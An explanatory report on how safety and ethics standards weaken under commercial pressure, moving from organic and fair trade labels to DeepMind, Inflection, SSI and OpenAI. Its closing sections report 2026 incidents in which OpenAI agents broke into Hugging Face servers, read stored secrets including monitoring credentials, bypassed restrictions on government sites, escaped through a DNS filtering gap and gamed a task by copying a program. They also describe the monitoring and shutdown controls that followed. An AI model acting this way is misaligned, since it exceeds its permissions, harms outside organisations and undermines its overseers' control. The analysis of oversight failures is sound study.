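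Food Consumer's *Industry Watchdog* (2016) reported that by late 2016 the Cornucopia Institute was accusing the US Department of Agriculture of quietly allowing the certification of more than 100 soil-less operations. The institute also filed a legal complaint against several agribusinesses and their certifiers. In 2017, the National Organic Standards Board voted 8 to 7 against a ban on hydroponics. Organic farms and campaigners took the department to court, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld its decision to keep hydroponic farms eligible for the organic label. The movement lost this dispute, though the close vote suggests that people who knew the standard well disagreed about what it required.

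Rules for hens became stricter, but slowly. Some large egg producers had met the requirement for outdoor access by attaching roofed porches to their barns. A 2017 rule would have ended this, but the department withdrew it the following year under a new administration. A similar rule in 2023 excluded enclosed porches from the definition of outdoor space but gave existing poultry farms until January 2029 to provide that space. An organic egg in 2026 could therefore still come from a hen that had never been on open ground.

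Farmers who wanted more than the federal standard began adding their own labels. The Real Organic Project, started in 2018, certifies farms that already hold the federal certificate, grow their crops in soil and keep their animals on pasture. The ceiling does not prevent this because a farm can keep its federal certificate without the extra label. The project was still accepting farms in 2026, and Real Organic Project's *Churchtown* (2026) advertised a September conference for farmers and shoppers at a dairy. Another such label, Regenerative Organic Certified, adds requirements on soil, animal welfare and farmworkers.

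These labels let committed growers keep a stricter practice, but shoppers have to learn what they mean. A company can also describe its food as regenerative without meeting the organic standard. *What's holding organic back?* (Crawford, 2026) reports that the organic industry sees competition from such claims and doubts about the value and integrity of organic certification as obstacles to reaching $100 billion in sales.

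### Fair trade and the Starbucks exception

Fair trade labels are based on private standards. The system began with Dutch coffee in 1988. Companies that use the label pay organized groups of small farmers at least a set minimum price, plus a premium for community projects. If farmers ask, buyers are also supposed to pay up to 60 percent in advance, so farmers don't have to borrow at ruinous interest rates before the harvest. An international body, now called Fairtrade International, has coordinated the national licensing organizations since 1997. The American organization was TransFair USA.

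At first, an American company had to buy at least 5 percent of its coffee on fair trade terms to use the label. In 2000, as activists prepared to protest outside its shops, Starbucks agreed to sell some fair trade coffee. TransFair waived the 5 percent rule and let the company join at about 1 percent.

There was a reasonable case for the waiver. If a large chain buys 200 million pounds of coffee a year and only 1 percent of it is fair trade, that is still 2 million pounds, ten times what a committed small roaster buys if its total is 200,000 pounds. Farmers therefore gain far more from the chain. But the chain can display the same label as a roaster that pays fair trade prices for every bag, and it has no obligation to buy more the next year. Small roasters called this free-riding. TransFair also had a financial reason to welcome big buyers, since it collected a fee on each pound sold under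 its label.

The guaranteed minimum price of $1.26 a pound did not rise with inflation, so it lost 39 percent of its purchasing power between 1988 and 2005. Buyers benefited from this without having to campaign for a lower price. The international body later raised the minimum several times, but Jaffee and Howard (2016), in *Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, calculate that by 2014 it would have had to reach $2.70 to match its original value.

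The most divisive change was admitting plantations, where hired workers grow the crop on someone else's land. Fairtrade International certified plantations for tea, then bananas, and later flowers and other crops. By 2012 its certified plantations employed 187,500 workers, 46 percent more than in 2008. It still excluded plantations from coffee, cocoa, sugar and several other crops. Small farmers wanted to keep this exclusion because in 2011 they could sell only 31 percent of their harvests on fair trade terms, and plantations would have competed for the same buyers.

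TransFair renamed itself Fair Trade USA, left the international fair trade system and allowed plantations to certify any crop. Its chief executive, Paul Rice, argued that the old rules excluded hired farmworkers, whom he called "the poorest of the poor." Opponents agreed that these workers needed protection but thought a label designed for small farmers was the wrong way to provide it. Whether the change diluted the standard depends partly on whether fair trade is meant to help only small farmers or hired workers too.

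Five small roasters left TransFair, the American fair trade certifier, in protest in the 2000s. By 2011 almost all of the small and medium-sized companies committed to the movement had left, so TransFair had fewer clients who wanted strict rules.

### Stricter rivals

In many industries, campaigners create a strict standard that later faces competition from weaker ones. Jaffee and Howard cite forestry, tuna fishing and green building as examples. Large companies that dislike a standard may weaken it from within, attack its credibility or set up an easier one.

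In the United States, fair trade followed a different course. TransFair had no American competitor until 2006, so the standard weakened inside the organization that controlled it. The rival labels that followed were stricter in many respects. To compare them, Jaffee and Howard examined twelve standards documents from the four labels then on sale. The main differences in the mid-2010s were these:

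| | Fair Trade USA | Fairtrade America | Fair for Life | Small Producers' Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US sales | 1998 | 2012 | 2006 | 2012 |
| Minimum share of a company's purchases | None | None | Yes | 5%, rising to 25% |
| Minimum certified content in a mixed product | 20% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Plantations | Any crop | Not for coffee, cocoa and some others | Any crop | None |
| Small farmers' role in governance | None | 4 of 11 board seats | None | Own the label |

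Which label was strictest depended on the issue. Fair for Life admitted plantations growing any crop, but it was the only label that checked labor practices along the whole supply chain, including in the rich countries where companies sold the product. Fairtrade America had the strongest rules on hired labor. The Small Producers' Symbol avoided the issue of hired labor by excluding plantations, and it set higher minimum prices than the international system.

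In 2014 the strictest label, the Small Producers' Symbol, covered only 60 farmer groups and nine licensed companies, while Fair Trade USA kept Starbucks, Dole and other large companies. Jaffee and Howard conclude that stricter labels generally operated at a smaller scale.

Their comparison covers the text of the standards, which can differ from what farmers experience. For instance, buyers often ignored the requirement to pay in advance, and a farmers' group may not feel strong enough to insist on it. A labor rights organization also accused Fair for Life of keeping a chocolate company certified after the company interfered with a union drive.

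### What made dilution easier

Jaffee and Howard (2010) draw four lessons from the histories of organic and fair trade, concerning the speed of growth, the size of the participants, the design of the governing bodies and the movement's response.

Comparing the histories of fair trade and organic farming cannot show whether fast growth or the involvement of large companies did more damage to the standards, because the two happened together in both cases. Global fair trade sales rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to over $7 billion about a decade later, largely through deals with big brands. A certifier that wants to grow quickly needs large buyers, and a large buyer can ask for terms that a small roaster would never get. Organic farming also grew fast and attracted giant food companies.

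The governing bodies differed much more. The Department of Agriculture must publish proposed rules and accept comments, and opponents can sue it. The organic movement could therefore object in several ways, although companies could use the same procedures and had more money for lobbying. At TransFair, the chief executive had considerable power, and groups from the wider movement had little say in decisions. Fairtrade International originally gave small farmers no vote, but they pressed for one and by 2014 held half the seats in its general assembly. Its rules on plantations stayed stricter than the American ones.

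Campaigners were most effective when they faced a specific proposal. The organic movement defeated proposals to allow sewage sludge and antibiotics, which were easy to explain to shoppers. When a minimum price loses a little value every year, protesters have no obvious date to object. Dissatisfied fair trade roasters could leave, and their departure helped create demand for stricter labels but did not restore the original standard for the companies that stayed.

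### Applying fair trade's history to AI labs

*Social movement lessons from the fair trade movement* (Harris, 2021) covers the movement's history since the 1940s and draws lessons for other campaigns. Harris later applied the report to AI in a comment on Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023), an Effective Altruism Forum essay. Large companies' involvement in fair trade seemed to have weakened existing standards and led to more weak certification schemes. Harris thought this was "weak additional evidence" for heavily restricting AI labs' say in safety decisions and for monitoring them closely.

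Harris wrote in the comment that fair trade differs from AI safety in many ways, and guessed that shutting the labs out of safety decisions entirely would be counterproductive. Harris saw the history as a reason to take precautions against co-optation from the start. In the earlier report, Harris had found that working with mainstream companies changes consumer behavior much faster than building separate supply chains, but can also lower standards. Harris also warned that flexible standards may be especially easy to lower.

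Harris also advised movements to keep the number of competing certification schemes small. The American experience complicates this advice, since TransFair waived its purchase rule when it had no competitor, and later schemes were mostly stricter. The quality of a single standard depends on the organization that controls it. For AI, it therefore matters who can change a shared safety standard and whether the labs that must meet it also pay or appoint their assessors.

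Small, strict schemes are also less useful in AI than in coffee. Farmers who sell under the Small Producers' Symbol receive its higher prices even if Starbucks ignores it. A small lab that follows a strict safety standard may make its own models safer, but it cannot protect the public from a more dangerous model that a competitor releases.

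## Small safety-minded labs that were bought, hired away or stayed independent

A small lab that wants to influence how the most powerful AI is built can sell itself to a company that can afford to build it, as DeepMind did in 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the number one risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

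Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best AI developers into one team. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, notes that people sometimes compared this plan to the Manhattan Project. Unlike a race to the top, the plan doesn't require rivals to copy the team's safety measures, as long as the team is careful and far ahead of everyone else.

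### The terms of DeepMind's sale

Some of DeepMind's early backers had priorities other than safety. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, the investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of an early £2 million in funding, and had said that his biggest fear was that advanced AI would take too long to arrive. Facebook tried to buy the company, but Google acquired it in January 2014 for about $600 million, giving Thiel and other early investors a 5,000 percent return.

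DeepMind's founders asked Google for conditions as well as money. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported at the time that Google had agreed to create an ethics board as part of the deal. Later reports described a ban on military and surveillance uses of DeepMind's technology, and an agreement that gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence the lab built. These terms were strong on paper, because a board that controlled the technology could refuse to let Google sell it.

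Outsiders could not check whether the board used this power. Three years after the sale, The Guardian found that DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. Senior staff nevertheless cited the board as part of the company's effort to "lead the way" on ethics.

Mallaby describes a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans there, then drew on what they had heard when they helped start OpenAI. This angered Hassabis and ended the hope of a single team.

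### Failed talks on independence

DeepMind's founders also tried to separate the lab from Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward a spin-out. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. The founders' proposals included a partial spin-out and a non-profit-style legal structure. They argued that no single corporation should control such powerful AI.

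Google ended the talks with DeepMind in April 2021, so it kept the lab's technology. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work.

The founders' dependence on Google's money weakened their position. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and at that rate Hoffman's billion dollars would have lasted less than two years. Google also wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Google had paid for the research and had little reason to give it up.

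DeepMind had already lost control of a smaller project when Google took over its health unit in 2018. The unit made Streams, an app that gave British hospital staff real-time patient data, and had repeatedly promised never to share data with Google. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*, DeepMind seemed to be weakening that commitment. The promise had depended on the two companies staying separate, and Google could end that separation.

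In April 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed Google's management, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, with Hassabis in charge. DeepMind had failed to become independent, but its leader now ran most of Google's AI research, including work on the Gemini models.

That arrangement lasted a little over three years. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs daily operations from California and answers directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab. Google denied that power was moving to California and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

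The change came after Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines and the company had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. Hassabis's influence over how Google developed AI had rested partly on the lab's success, so these setbacks probably made it harder for the lab to ask for more time.

### How the ban on military work ended

The military ban in the 2014 sale covered only DeepMind. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The staff protests are the better-documented cause of that pledge, though DeepMind's ban may have made it easier to imagine.

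Later in 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles it had pledged to follow. Its main competitors did not follow. The same month, Microsoft's president and Amazon's founder said publicly that their companies would keep working with the military.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis, who had helped negotiate the original ban, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI development. His view may have changed as AI became more important to national defense. Competition had also changed, because OpenAI and Meta had already loosened their restrictions on military use.

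In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the department named eight companies with such agreements. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products.

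More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words." Nolan also reports that Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, spent months lobbying against the deal inside the company and resigned in June.

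In October Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She no longer believed the company's technology would benefit society overall, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Other staff told the BBC they had left or were preparing to leave.

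Some London staff instead began a union drive in May 2026. Google declined voluntary recognition and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. On November 12 two unions asked a government committee to trigger a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union officer's complaint that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents and had acted in good faith.

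By December a vote among about 1,200 staff was approaching. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organizers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, including technology that would let militaries automate killing. This would protect individual employees, but Google could still give the work to someone else or sell the Pentagon a finished model, so the right would be a much weaker protection than the 2014 ban.

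The 2018 protests ended a contract, but the 2026 protests had not done so by early December. The 2018 petition had several times as many signatures. Google also had less to gain from refusing in 2026, because the Pentagon could buy similar services from seven other companies.

### What Google would have done without DeepMind

DeepMind's defenders can point to its safety work inside Google. The lab kept its safety teams through the merger and publishes a good deal of research on controlling very capable AI, including a 145-page account of its approach in 2025. It has also written a safety framework that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Legg still works there on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

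Some of this would probably have happened without DeepMind. Google Brain dates from 2011, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Several of Brain's researchers helped write an influential 2016 paper on practical problems in AI safety. Google was also cautious about releasing chatbots. It announced one called LaMDA in 2021 but did not open a chatbot to the general public until 2023, when competition from ChatGPT forced it to. Brain's staff had built LaMDA, so Google's caution was probably not due to DeepMind alone.

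Comparing Google with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not buy a lab like DeepMind, gives a rough idea of DeepMind's effect on Google. By 2026 all three companies were supplying AI for classified military work. DeepMind's founders may have delayed this at Google, but they did not prevent it.

The comparison favors DeepMind on safety research. Google publishes far more than Amazon on how advanced AI might escape human control. Google also employs more AI researchers, which could explain part of the gap. But much of this work comes from teams that grew out of a safety group DeepMind set up in London years before the merger, and it is harder to see how Google would have gotten such a group without DeepMind.

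The comparison is also incomplete, because if DeepMind had not joined Google, it might have joined Facebook or run short of money. The sale gave Google some of the world's best AI researchers, who helped it compete and made it more careful. On the available evidence, DeepMind probably led Google to do more safety research but made little lasting difference to what Google was willing to sell.

### Inflection's move to Microsoft

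Suleyman left DeepMind for a policy job at Google in 2019. In 2022 he, Hoffman and the former DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan founded Inflection, which made Pi, a chatbot meant to be kind and supportive. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, so its directors had to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and joined six larger companies in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

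In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff. Suleyman became head of a new consumer AI division. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. Britain's competition regulator found that the deal counted as a merger but cleared it because it would not harm competition.

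Inflection was a public benefit corporation, so its directors had a duty to consider the public benefit, but that duty did not stop employees from taking other jobs. Microsoft hired the team and licensed Inflection's models without taking on its public purpose. DeepMind's founders had at least made Google agree to conditions, though they could not enforce them for long.

In November 2025 Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence," which would stay under human control and serve people. He may have changed Microsoft's practice from within, but the announcement is weak evidence of that, because Microsoft already had its own rules on responsible AI and had made the same White House commitments as Inflection.

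### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A lab without customers can't lose them to a faster rival, so it gives up little by waiting, as long as its investors are patient.

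So far they have been generous. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three funding rounds:

| Date | Raised | Company's reported value |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

Sutskever's investors do not necessarily share his concerns. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the first backers, had opposed California's AI safety bill, according to *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival* in The Verge. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has also invested.

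Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2025. SSI refused, but co-founder Daniel Gross left to join Meta's superintelligence lab, and Ilya Sutskever took over as chief executive.

Nvidia's investment gave SSI priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. Sutskever had seemed less interested in scale the year before, when he thought the age of scaling up AI was giving way to another age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He later said that SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up." Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that Nvidia will probably get its money back by selling processors.

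By late November 2026 SSI had about 50 employees and had not released a model, a product or a research paper. Gavin Baker, one of its investors, had said it would launch a model in August, but no launch followed. Globes also reported that investors were thought to be pressing for signs of progress. FutureSearch estimates a 3 percent chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, and a 40 percent chance that it will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

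Sutskever has softened the original plan slightly, saying that even a lab aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. SSI has otherwise kept its promise for more than two years. But the promise has cost its investors little so far, because there is no sign that SSI has a finished model it could sell. SSI is also secretive, so other labs have no published method or safety policy to copy from it.

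### What spread to other labs

Of the three, only DeepMind clearly changed how other labs work. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI published a method for training AI from human feedback. People chose the better of two examples of a system's behavior, and the system learned to produce more of what they preferred. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT, and it became standard across the industry.

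The evidence for this influence is good because the paper lists its authors and later work cites it. But OpenAI deserves at least as much credit, since its researchers led the project and turned the method into a product. The method also made chatbots more useful, which gave labs a commercial reason to adopt it.

DeepMind's more demanding measures had less influence. Microsoft and Amazon declined to match Google's weapons pledge even while it was in force, and the ethics board was too secret to serve as an example. DeepMind's largest effect on the industry may have been helping to inspire a rival its founders did not want. The prospect of Google controlling the most advanced AI helped persuade Musk and others that the world needed a second safety-minded lab. They founded OpenAI, which soon became DeepMind's fiercest competitor.

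## OpenAI's change from safety-minded non-profit to market leader

OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google that no shareholder could direct. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and several researchers announced a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. They reasoned that its staff could publish freely and put the public first because it had no investors to repay.

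In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI as well as careful with it, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." It promised that its main duty was to humanity, but it also expected to need substantial resources. Most of its later changes came from the difficulty of getting those resources without taking on duties to the people who supplied them.

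### The promise to step aside

The charter's most unusual commitment was meant to prevent a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

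OpenAI could lose its whole business by keeping this promise, but it alone decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to success. Two labs that were equally close could each decide that the other was not ahead.

OpenAI has never invoked the clause. It came closest in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Altman reportedly asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies. Amodei declined. The promise survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan. But in April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without it, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, with the clause intact.

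### Computing power and Microsoft's money

Training larger models soon cost more than donors would give. OpenAI received only about $130 million of the $1 billion its backers had pledged, and Musk left the board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the non-profit. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything above that. The cap was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful.

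Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI said the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but this "would mean changing our focus," so it would license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison, a programmer, traced the wording of this condition over the years and found that it appeared to end in April 2026.

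Once competitors were willing to pay more for computing power, a lab like OpenAI could not stay at the frontier on its old income. Rising rents affected careful growers in much the same way in Guthman's account of California.

In late 2020 Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues. The group included some of OpenAI's most safety-minded leaders, and the next year they founded a competitor, Anthropic. Amodei has denied the common claim that the Microsoft deal caused the split, saying that the disagreement was about how to commercialize AI, not whether to.

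Anthropic then added to the pressure on OpenAI. Employees later told The Atlantic that managers had rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion. OpenAI now had the kind of product business that in 2019 it had hoped to avoid.

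Former employees' accounts suggest that commercial work affected OpenAI's safety research well before the company closed any safety team. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls that there was still space for research without a commercial use while the business was starting up. Another former employee describes a later review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications. A former researcher says staff could make claims about AI's benefits much more easily than claims about its drawbacks. These accounts come from only two or three people, who can't speak for the whole company.

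### The board crisis of November 2023

The non-profit's board still had the formal power to overrule the business. It could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

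It is less clear that the directors acted because of safety concerns. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out product safety and the pace of development as causes. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The crisis is stronger evidence about OpenAI's structure than about anyone's motives. The board had the legal authority it needed, but the staff could move to Microsoft, which already had the computing power and a license to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff four months later, so its offer to OpenAI's employees was probably serious.

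### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The promise was for a fixed amount, not a share of what OpenAI acquired later. If a lab's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 total would be only 2.5 percent of its 2026 total. Even so, people familiar with the team told reporters that it never received the promised amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

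Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. OpenAI continued to do safety research, but it had made a measurable promise and apparently did not keep it, which supports an accusation of safety-washing.

### The 2025 restructuring

Investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits, and OpenAI at first planned to end the non-profit's control. Former employees and charities objected. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan in court.

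In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted a compromise. The business became a public benefit corporation with no profit cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent. A safety committee of the foundation's board kept the power to stop a release. Not For Private Gain lists continued state oversight and a mostly independent board among the safeguards that survived, but finds that the non-profit lost its right to govern any AGI OpenAI builds.

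OpenAI's mission statement drew more attention than these details. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word "safely" disappeared from it. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates the deletion to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The deletion matters less than the loss of control over AGI, and it is weaker evidence of a change of heart than it seems, because the new sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 charter.

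### How OpenAI's models reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's models began getting into other organizations' computers without permission. Months before the most serious case, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to be released on time, according to a New York Times report in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees told the newspaper that no new security measures followed. They spoke anonymously, but its reporters saw the messages.

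OpenAI replied that it took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster.

OpenAI's own investigation supports the employees' worry. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes the company's technical report. In May, an internal team saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) using an improvised message board inside the company's network. The team also saw agents going online without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity involving the message board, but on-call staff let the test continue.

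In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to complete cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do. But training may have encouraged the behavior, since some models had earned rewards for exploiting flaws in their surroundings when their usual tools failed. One agent copied a program it was supposed to recreate and received credit for finishing the task.

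More cases became public in September. An agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, and OpenAI told the authorities only three months later. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Other agents had used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau.

### Two pauses and the controls that followed

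OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first responded to the Hugging Face breach. It immediately stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while staff looked for better evidence that the models would behave as intended.

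OpenAI had a second reason for caution because it had concluded on August 7 that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the Critical level of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI adopted this policy in December 2023, after Anthropic had published a similar one. The 2025 version requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level.

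The company also expanded its automated monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the jobs it monitors. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the job unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not plan to bill customers for the monitoring. Anthropic said that it did not itself need to slow down.

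On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before a person shut it down.

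On September 25, hours after disclosing further incidents, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models. It decided to abandon the escaped model's training run and start a new one. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

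Three controls followed:

- Frontier models no longer have internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.
- A central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if the system itself goes down.
- OpenAI wants written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, full safety cases, meaning structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, are still an aspiration.

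In November OpenAI also agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company.

The 35-second stop directly addresses the September failure. It would not have helped in June, when staff saw an alert and decided to continue, because the 35 seconds start only once someone decides to intervene. The new rule that staff must rule out a serious alert or pause the job is therefore at least as important. The rule could still fail if staff treat real warnings as false alarms when a release is close.

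### Whether commercial pressure absorbed OpenAI

Commercial pressure explains most of what happened between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI needed money for computing power, and each new source weakened the arrangements that had set it apart. The profit cap disappeared and the non-profit lost its claim on AGI. Customers and products also gave managers a reason to keep to release dates, and they reportedly cited that reason when employees warned them in 2026.

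The two pauses fit that explanation less well. OpenAI delayed its own work and accepted a large monitoring burden while a leading competitor carried on. This may be because OpenAI was founded on concern about AI and still had people, structures and habits that made pausing easier.

The evidence on whether OpenAI's long-serving staff stayed cautious is mixed. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, has worked there since 2017. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down. He also wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Amodei, Sutskever and Leike had all left. And according to employees whom 杨 cites, Greg Brockman was one of two executives who made most of the everyday security decisions, so being a co-founder evidently didn't guarantee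 caution.

The original structure seems to have mattered even less. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not credit the charter, the foundation or the board with the decision to pause. The Preparedness Framework did provide a threshold and a reason to strengthen safeguards before release, but it came eight years after OpenAI's founding, and the company's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees it. Former OpenAI staff wrote Anthropic's earlier policy, so part of the founding influence may have returned through a competitor.

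OpenAI's habits are a better candidate. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, so it could extend that system. It also published detailed accounts of its failures, which let outsiders see how many warnings it had missed. Disclosure was uneven, though, as Australia's three-month wait shows.

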